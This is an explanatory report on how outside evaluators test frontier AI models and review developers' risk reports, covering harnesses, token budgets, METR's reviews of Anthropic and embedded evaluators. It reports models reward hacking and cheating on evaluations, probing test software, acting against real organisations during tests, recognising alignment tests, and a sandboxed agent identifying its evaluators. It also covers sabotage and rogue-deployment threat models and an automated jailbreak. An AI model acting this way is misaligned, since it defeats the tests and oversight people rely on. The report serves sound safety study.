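Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. METR also reviews companies' own risk reports.

Both government institutes have dropped the word "safety" from their names. AISI was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISSI, was first the US AI Safety Institute and then, until 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber skills. AISI also tests how models behave when no one has asked them to do harm. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to tamper, without permission, with software that others rely on.

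Government evaluators don't need developers' money, but politics can affect their access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that the White House asked the two companies to keep their September releases (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report that the administration had reversed its request by 11 October.

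American government testing has also become harder to follow. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the administration disclosed neither the framework nor its metrics. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISSI officials would answer to two White House officials. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A developer may truthfully say that the US government tested its model while customers cannot learn what the test found.

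### Tools and budgets

In its May 2026 guidance, OpenAI recommends choosing the harness to suit the claim being tested. To compare models, evaluators should use the same tasks, scoring, budget and harness (or set of harnesses) for every model. To find out what one model can do, they should use the strongest set-up a capable user could reasonably have. A single test can seldom do both well, because a shared harness may suit one model better than another.

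Harnesses matter most in long tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. The model did better when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant details of earlier work as a session grows. An evaluator whose harness lacked this feature would have underestimated the model.

OpenAI reasonably asks outsiders who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline with Codex, its coding agent, because many users rely on it. It also suggests Codex's open-source version as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents, including those of other developers. This could favour OpenAI's models if they work especially well with Codex, so a fair comparison would also use other harnesses.

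The computing budget can also change the result. AISI tested seven models on multi-step cyberattacks in two custom-built ranges. Raising the budget tenfold, from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI's guidance, which cites the AISI evaluation. If the 59% is a relative gain, a model that had completed 10 steps of an attack could complete about 16 with the larger budget. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the test didn't find the models' limit. AISI later found that budget caps also affect how quickly frontier models seem to improve.

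A model that rarely succeeds at an attack can still be dangerous if attempts are cheap. For example, if it succeeds in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $40, a success costs $800 on average, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI therefore suggests that reports consider the expected cost per success as well as the success rate.

Tests of safeguards also depend on tools. When AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, they used Codex to build a harness that inserted the jailbreak into each conversation and kept it working over many turns. Someone typing prompts by hand might have found the same weakness without realising how much automation could help an attacker exploit it. OpenAI adds that testers can exaggerate a risk by using a much larger budget than any likely attacker would have.

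### Successes that came from cheating

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of the longest task, measured by the time a person would need, that the model is predicted to complete at a chosen success rate. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate was about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's account of METR's evaluation.

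A few cheated tasks can change an evaluation's conclusion when the result is near the threshold. Suppose a model appears to complete 12 of 20 ten-hour tasks but cheated on 4 of those 12. Counting the cheated tasks as failures lowers its success rate from 60% to 40%. If the threshold is 50%, the model no longer counts as able to do ten-hour tasks.

The corrected figure may underestimate the model's ability if evaluators count runs with cheating as failures, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to complete it honestly. In a hacking test, finding the shortcut may itself take dangerous skill. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, if there is time. Otherwise readers need both the corrected and uncorrected figures, which METR's evaluation provided.

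METR's experience wasn't unusual. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked for cheating had attempted it, and that AISI had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. AISI counts any shortcut that breaks the rules or goes outside the task's scope as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Without being told to cheat, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the testing software for the answer.

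The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports cheating rates ranging from 7.8% (about 37 of 475 runs) for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (about 67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs for each model tested. If the runs were independent, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences among the three OpenAI models, at 11.4%, 12.6% and 14.1%, could easily be due to chance. Cheating didn't clearly rise or fall with model capability, and AISI thinks training methods strongly affect how often models cheat.

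These figures count attempts to cheat that a language model found by searching the records. AISI refined this monitor to reduce false alarms, but treats the figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. For its published capability results, AISI also has people read the transcripts. It knows of no cheating that escaped these reviewers and inflated a result, though this is reassuring only about the kinds of cheating they can recognise.

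Asking the models about their attempted cheating would not have been enough, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. They sometimes called it permitted, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Claude Opus 4.7 controls how much reasoning it writes, and it seldom wrote any for the action in question. In other cases, a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway. Access to reasoning traces helps evaluators, but AISI's results suggest evaluators also need to check what the model did.

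The International Network recommends switching off internet access unless the test needs it, so that a model can't look up answers. But real attackers have the internet, so AISI had given its agents access until some of them acted against real people and organisations during a test. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that most testing has resumed with tighter internet controls. The controls are needed, but they may make the tests less like a real attack and lead evaluators to underestimate what a model could do outside the test.

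### Models that recognise a test

A model could also get a misleadingly low score by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. To test GPT-5.5 for this, Apollo created situations suggesting that a high score might lead the model's developers to remove the tested ability or block its release. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly in two versions of one test and scored 99.6% in another, showing almost no sign of sandbagging.

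But Apollo also read the model's reasoning. In 52% of the samples from the sandbagging tests, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. It found none in comparison samples. A model that recognises such a test might answer honestly because it expects someone to check, and might still underperform when it thinks its answers have real consequences.

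The comparison suggests that something in the sandbagging scenarios made the model suspicious, since it showed no suspicion in the other samples. Future tests would be more convincing if the threat to the model were less obvious. The 48% of samples without clear signs of suspicion are also somewhat reassuring, because the overall scores mean that GPT-5.5 answered nearly all of those correctly too. It may still have been suspicious without saying so.

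Hiding a test from a capable agent is hard. AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep it from affecting anything outside. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. An agent that can do this may recognize an evaluation even if the test question contains no clues.

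OpenAI's guidance leaves open how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour, although it cites Apollo's work as an example of good reporting. Its advice to use the strongest harness works for measuring a model's ability. The right harness for measuring what a model tends to do is less clear, because different harnesses may produce different kinds of misbehaviour.

### Why "we found no dangerous capability" is a lower bound

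Suppose evaluators test whether a model can carry out a 30-step cyberattack, and its best attempt stops at step 18. This result is a lower bound on the model's capability, because the model might get further with ten times the budget, a better harness, extra training or a person who helps with step 19. If evaluators report no dangerous capability, the lower bound they found is below the danger threshold, but the model's actual capability could still be above it.

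AISI acknowledged in 2024 that it was far from being able to claim that its methods came close to measuring the limit of a model's capabilities. OpenAI says that when results are still improving at the largest feasible budget, the report should call them a lower bound. By that standard, the 100-million-token results on AISI's ranges can't show that a model is incapable of completing an attack.

Evaluators can strengthen a negative result by increasing the budget until performance levels off, although a different harness might raise the plateau. They should also remove the safeguards and check the transcripts for refusals and broken tasks, such as one with a missing file, which no model could finish. Finally, they need to test the whole route to harm. AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between types of cyber task, so failure at one type is weak evidence of failure at the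 others.

Retraining a model is a harder test of its safety. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it to be as dangerous as possible in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a malicious user could turn it into. This test is especially important for a model that anyone can download and retrain. Few outsiders had the equipment to run it, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results instead. It changed the training procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. Their review makes the result more credible, but OpenAI still ran the experiments itself.

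Evaluators can also check their method's detection power by seeing whether it finds an ability in a model that they know has it.

A finding that a model can't do a dangerous task is also more reliable when the model fails by a wide margin. If it fails even the easiest parts, evaluators could have underestimated it considerably and still be right that it can't do the whole task. If it fails only at the last step, a small improvement in the harness could be enough for it to succeed.

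Evaluators might report that a model with no safeguards failed in all 20 attempts at an attack, and that it made no further progress after half the maximum budget. This is much more informative than "no dangerous capability", but even if the attempts were independent, a model with a true success rate of almost 14% could produce the same result. The report also needs a date, because AISI recommends retesting after major updates, after the developer adds tools such as web search, and after outsiders find new ways to draw out a model's abilities.

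### Days instead of weeks

Most of these improvements take time, and testers have been getting less of it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that some now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. On AISI's 2024 timetable, a few days would be enough only for the automated tests. AISI warned that those tests give low confidence that evaluators have seen the most a model can do, so a rushed evaluation is least reliable for the claim developers most want to make, that a model lacks dangerous capabilities.

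Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model with others and quickly reach its usage limit. If an evaluator's share were 250,000 tokens a minute, one attempt that uses 100 million tokens would take nearly seven hours, and ten attempts at each of ten tasks would take 28 days. An evaluator with five days would have to reduce the tokens per attempt, the number of tasks or the number of attempts, and each cut makes it easier to miss a dangerous ability. AISI has released software that stops testing where a result is precise and continues where it is uncertain, which should save some time, but not the several weeks needed.

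Cost also limits outside testing. Chris Canal, the head of the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that somebody had asked his firm for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, based on serious unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Existing benchmarks are cheaper, but many leading models already get high scores on routine cyber tests.

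Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, thinks these problems largely come from testers' dependence on developers. Companies give access voluntarily, he told Axios, so "you have to stay on their good side". A tester can do that without falsifying results, for example by accepting a short deadline, and an outsider reading the final report would see nothing wrong.

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that testing just before release is too late, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or the developer's own tests. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also finds that risks now emerge while developers are still building the model. Testing during training would give outsiders more time, but the version they tested would be less like the one customers use. Developers would need tests at both stages, and would have to give outsiders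 access much earlier than they usually do.

### What outsiders add when they can't certify

In 2024, AISI considered the science too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. It valued them for checking companies' claims, finding problems that developers could fix, and preparing governments for new risks. The field has grown since then, but AISI's aims were still modest in October 2026. It wanted to help establish best practices that might later become technical standards, and wasn't seeking to impose requirements on developers. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that doubts remain about the science and the evaluators' independence.

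In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, identifies three uses for outsiders. They can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning, as in the review of gpt-oss. They can test a claim with their own methods, as METR and Apollo do. They can also supply expertise the developer lacks. For instance, OpenAI had biologists try their own scenarios on helpful-only models and judge how much the answers would help a novice.

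Repeating a developer's test and running a different one catch different mistakes. An outsider who repeats the test can find a coding error, but if the original measures the wrong thing, the repeat will too. For example, a biology quiz might test textbook knowledge instead of the skills whose absence keeps someone from making a weapon. A different test may avoid that flaw, but if its results disagree with the developer's, it can be hard to tell whether the model, the harness or the scoring caused the difference. The Forum notes that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results difficult to compare.

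The Forum, an industry body with an interest in keeping outside assessment flexible, describes it as a complement to companies' internal work. But if the developer decides which of these jobs outsiders do, it can ask them to confirm its strongest evidence without examining its weakest.

### What a report should disclose

Without standards, readers have to judge each evaluation from its report. OpenAI and ISED, writing for the international network of government institutes, have both proposed what evaluators should include:

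| Subject | OpenAI | ISED |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the test compares systems, estimates capability or tests safeguards | The question it addresses and the kind of use it applies to |
| Tasks and scoring | Enough detail to show what the test measures | Data, metrics, procedure and the reasons for choosing them |
| System tested | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards | Version, settings and prompts |
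| Effort | Tokens, attempts, time, cost and methods of elicitation | No separate item |
| Reliability | Checks for reward hacking, refusals, contamination, sandbagging and evaluation awareness | Confidence intervals, limits of the benchmark and errors by automated judges |
| Conflicts of interest | No separate item | The evaluator's relationship with the developer |

OpenAI's list is better suited to agents, whose results depend heavily on budget and tools, while ISED's deals better with chance and the evaluator's interests. In ISED's example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may be no better.

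ISED would let evaluators withhold dangerous details, working jailbreaks and most of their test questions. Evaluators could still describe how they built the test and share the sensitive parts with governments or the developer. This compromise is sensible because a reader can judge a biology test without learning how to make a pathogen.

Reflection's report on Beam falls short of these standards because it omits the number of tasks and attempts behind Irregular's results. Without those numbers, a reader can't calculate a margin of error or tell how hard Irregular tried.

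An evaluator may also find it hard to follow ISED's advice on conflicts of interest if its contract makes the terms confidential, as the OpenAI excerpts do. OpenAI has published some of those terms, which helps, but readers of a particular evaluation still need to know which ones applied. Neither list covers how many days the evaluators had with the model or whether the company removed anything from the report. An evaluator could easily state both in a sentence, and a company could permit this without revealing secrets about its model.

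## Outside reviews of company risk reports

Test results are only part of a developer's case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The rest covers how the company trained and monitors the models, and what they would have to do to cause serious harm. Some developers now set out this case in a risk report and ask outsiders to judge it. METR has reviewed a series of Anthropic's reports since 2025, and the terms of those reviews have changed considerably.

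### How a company argues that risk is low

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight claims. The main ones are that the models are unlikely to be good at doing harm unnoticed, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about does little expected harm, and that severe misalignment it hasn't noticed is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

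Anthropic gives four kinds of evidence against unnoticed, pervasive misalignment: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. It says each kind makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes from all four that it is very unlikely.

A reviewer has to ask whether all four pieces of evidence could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each, on its own, would divide the odds of hidden misalignment by three. If they are independent, together they divide the odds by 81. If a model that recognises tests could have defeated all of them, together they may divide the odds by little more than three. Anthropic acknowledges, as one limit of its argument, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

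### The first reviews

Anthropic's pilot report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It considered nine ways sabotage by a model could lead to catastrophe, such as hiding backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of later models, or copying itself out of the company. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and samples of data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and interviewed key employees.

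METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. METR published the list but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers, so readers have to trust that the answers were satisfactory.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It accepted Anthropic's conclusions about all nine routes to catastrophe but only "mostly" agreed with two of the general claims behind them: that Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR's main objection was that a model might act on misaligned impulses without writing them down, so monitoring its reasoning wouldn't reveal them. METR thought this unlikely and didn't think it created a significant risk in a model as limited as Opus 4.

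An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three and nine, largely because Anthropic revised its report in response to the draft. The revision is a useful result of outside review, but it means that the published verdict applies to a report the reviewer had helped to improve. For the next report in the series, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR published separate reviews of the February 2026 version it first received and the revised version from March.

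METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it found the argument weaker. It thought evaluation awareness might have made Anthropic's alignment tests less sensitive. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more. METR had access to five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, according to its full review.

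METR also said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A company can't have this evidence when it decides whether to release a model, and it bears mainly on harms that would show within weeks. A model that subtly sabotaged safety research, or waited for a better opportunity, could also go weeks without causing a major incident.

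In May, METR (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's case, on the risk that models could automate AI research and so speed up the development of more dangerous models. This time METR didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It objected to the use of a survey, because its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger of a large speed-up before research became fully automated. The review covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Neither the report nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic already had.

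### Four companies at once

A reviewer who responds to a company's report mostly answers the questions the company chose to address. METR instead built its own argument in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI.

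METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one hard to detect and shut down. The word "plausibly" leaves open whether any agent would have tried. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

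Because METR assessed the companies rather than particular products, it could consider models that the public had never used. But it chose not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a firm like Larkspur couldn't use the report to pick the safest supplier.

### Agreeing with a conclusion that the report doesn't establish

METR returned to Anthropic's misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight" because they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they thought this was mainly due to the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate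 for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Both judgements can be right, because a model must be both misaligned and capable to cause this kind of catastrophe. Suppose the evidence is weak and shows only that the chance of hidden misalignment is below 20%. If a misaligned model with these abilities would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is still below one in 5,000. If a more capable successor would have a one-in-ten chance, the same evidence shows only that the risk is below one in 50.

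METR's agreement about July's models therefore doesn't automatically apply to later ones. Its 2025 review also relied on the limits of what Opus 4 could do. As models improve, a company has to replace any argument based on such limits with better evidence of alignment or stronger safeguards.

Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The problem of detection power thus applies to a whole risk report as well as to a single test. Suppose a company would produce an equally reassuring report in 90% of cases where the risk was low and 60% of cases where it was high. Someone who was 90% sure beforehand that the risk was low should be only about 93% sure after reading it.

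METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had much deeper access for the two documents it published on 5 November about AI's role in speeding up AI research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports METR's own investigation. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) uses that investigation to evaluate the argument Anthropic made in August.

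According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or about half a year of one person's time. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

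METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark results. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

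That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways to analyse the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this very uncertain. It was more confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration.

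Access to the private report also let METR compare it with the public version, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes. The public version said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement wasn't false, but readers could just as easily have taken it to mean a speed-up of 1.4.

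In its review of the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. These findings are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high. A company that quoted only the agreement would omit the more important finding.

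### What companies could remove

A company can redact its own risk report, the outsider's review of it, or both. In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in its report, so readers had at least an outside opinion of the passages they couldn't see. METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable, since they covered technical details that could help competitors or people planning misuse.

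Redacting the review is more serious, because the review is how the public learns what the outsider thinks. The companies' powers over METR's later publications varied:

| Publication | Could a company stop it? | What could a company remove? | What did companies remove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No, but a company could withdraw before approving the use of its information | Non-public information about itself | Some supporting details, few of which METR thought important to its conclusions |
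| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Yes, Anthropic had a veto | Any part | Nothing |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November 2026 | No, according to Anthropic | Non-public information | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Companies could withdraw from the Frontier Risk Report silently, so readers know that four companies finished the process but can't tell from the report whether a fifth started it and left. METR acknowledges that a company could have withdrawn for any reason, and that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

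Even an unused veto can affect what the public learns, because reviewers who know that a company can block their work may soften it in advance. Jurkovic and colleagues say that they made only minor edits during Anthropic's review and changed none of their conclusions. Their harsh verdict makes this easy to believe. But readers can't learn from a published review how often companies have blocked other reviews.

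In November, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It did so in the opening paragraph of its assessment, and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, and that METR could freely share its most general conclusions about risk.

Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and arguably also a safety reason. But the best evidence about whether AI is speeding up research will often show how to speed it up, so a rule against helping competitors will tend to remove the most important evidence. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure about them.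 Outside scientists' opinions would be most useful for this kind of evidence.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had argued in September for publishing as much of this evidence as possible. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, so outsiders should investigate the main questions about risk as scientists would and publish enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. Companies could then copy each other's precautions, scientists outside the industry could join the debate about standards, and everyone could tell good evaluators from ones that are friendly to the companies. The November assessment falls well short of that last aim, because outsiders can't check how METR interpreted evidence they can't see.

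### The dispute over embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. He compared this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, and committed Anthropic to the proposal whether or not other companies followed.

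Other evaluators had been asking for something similar. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports Hobbhahn's objection to last-minute testing by citing a recent incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development than such tests take place. A test of the finished model also can't show whether a company's monitors cover all its uses of a model, or how staff respond to a warning. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But METR's work at Anthropic supports the argument, because no test of a finished model would have revealed the difference between the public and private estimates of research speed.

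Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started to receive this kind of access. The company was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. METR may publish its findings without a veto. Anthropic may redact predefined categories of sensitive information, but it also decides what falls into them.

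Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions, even if nobody bribes them or threatens their access. Critics of embedding call this cultural capture. An evaluator might start to regard a risky practice as normal because all the competent and friendly people nearby do. A company can't detect this by checking for shares or payments, and the evaluator might not notice it either.

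Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR's lack of independence predates anyone moving into the centre, and thinks that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside.

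The other objections concern size, money and power. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, the main product those companies sell. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation. RAND got the money from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, who work for a government.

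Gyges is right that embedded evaluators resemble bank supervisors in their position and access but can't order a company to do anything. The point about size is also strong. Fifteen interviews reached fewer than 1% of Anthropic's employees, and a team that small has to rely on the company to point out where the important evidence is.

METR's publications in October and November weaken the charge that it is too friendly to criticise Anthropic. METR called one of the company's arguments far from adequate, said that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, and questioned the wording of a public claim. But the publications don't show what METR might have written if it hadn't needed to keep the relationship.

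In the Frontier Risk Report, METR says that its need for good relations with companies influenced the design of the pilot and some smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it contested only the redactions it thought especially important. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions. This unusually frank account supports a moderate version of Gyges's case. METR's dependence on companies probably affected what it included, but there is no sign that it reversed a finding.

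Independence and access don't guarantee a good evaluation. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that evaluators also need expertise suited to the system they examine, EconoTimes reports.

### How much an audit leaves on trust

"METR reviewed it" could mean that METR read one document or that it spent eleven weeks on site. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how thorough an audit was. The table's last column lists what a reader would still have to assume.

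| Level | What the auditors do | What a reader must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly examine a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The company's information is accurate, and nothing elsewhere in the company changes the result |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | The company hasn't hidden or falsified something important |
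| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems and procedures | The company hasn't organised a deception good enough to survive this scrutiny |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any deception serious enough to matter | The auditors are competent and honest |

Brundage and colleagues published the scheme in January 2026 and described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They think every frontier developer should start at AAL-1 and the leading companies should soon aim for AAL-2. The top two levels aren't yet feasible because nobody has the technical and organisational means to check so much without relying on the company's word. Reaching them would first require pilots and new verification methods.

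The October review seems closest to AAL-1, since METR saw only the company's own report. The November assessment had some features of AAL-2, including interviews and extensive internal data, but addressed only one question. A full audit under the scheme would also cover deliberate misuse, the theft of models or users' data, and gradual social harms such as addiction. If Larkspur built its assistant on Claude, its customers could not learn from any of METR's reviews whether Anthropic protects their email.

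An assurance level describes how thoroughly auditors examined a company, not how safe the company is. A company could get a terrible result from an AAL-2 audit, so an advertisement that mentions only the level would be as uninformative as one that mentions only how many people entered a contest. Several of the scheme's designers work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo, and would benefit from more demand for audits. To keep standards high, the designers want a non-profit body with government-approved standards to be able to remove an auditor's accreditation.

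### Who should pay

The simplest arrangement is for the company to pay its auditor, as companies do for financial audits. This provides plenty of money and puts the cost on the business that creates the risk, but it gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years. A harsh report that raises the chance of dismissal by 30 percentage points costs the auditor $3 million in expected income. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

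With a pooled fund, such as the one Tech Policy Press proposed, an auditor's fee would not be tied to a particular report. The protection also depends on who chooses the auditor, because a company that can pick from a list still has a customer's power over the auditors on it. Researchers tested pooled payment together with random assignment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. A fund for AI would also need compulsory contributions, or developers could respond to several harsh reports by paying less.

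Government funding could be the most secure, and public inspectors can have legal powers that no contractor has. But they depend on politicians, as the reported White House request to keep new models from AISI showed. Governments would also need to pay enough to attract people who could otherwise work for the developers. Anthropic has said it will propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding. It is awkward for a company to design the system that will inspect it, though it may know better than anyone what access inspectors need.

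METR relies on a fourth source, charity, which avoids fees from the companies it reviews but not every financial connection to them. It also lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as having provided access and tokens. METR would still depend on companies for access regardless of who paid its salaries, unless it had a legal right to enter and inspect.

### What laws and accords require

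Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Illinois law signed in July as the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits will be annual and start in 2028.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It calls for independent outside evaluation of models that could pose risks across society. A developer can skip the evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Few evaluators are available, so the second exception could matter a good deal.

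The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know all the standards the auditors may have to check.

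Critics object that commitments like these leave "independent" undefined. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR, which takes no fees, could meet these criteria despite its social ties to Anthropic and its need for access. A large accounting firm with no social ties to Anthropic might also meet them if Anthropic's fee were a small part of its income. An official would still reject METR if worried mainly about cultural capture, or the accounting firm if worried mainly about fees.

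## Experiments on the testers themselves

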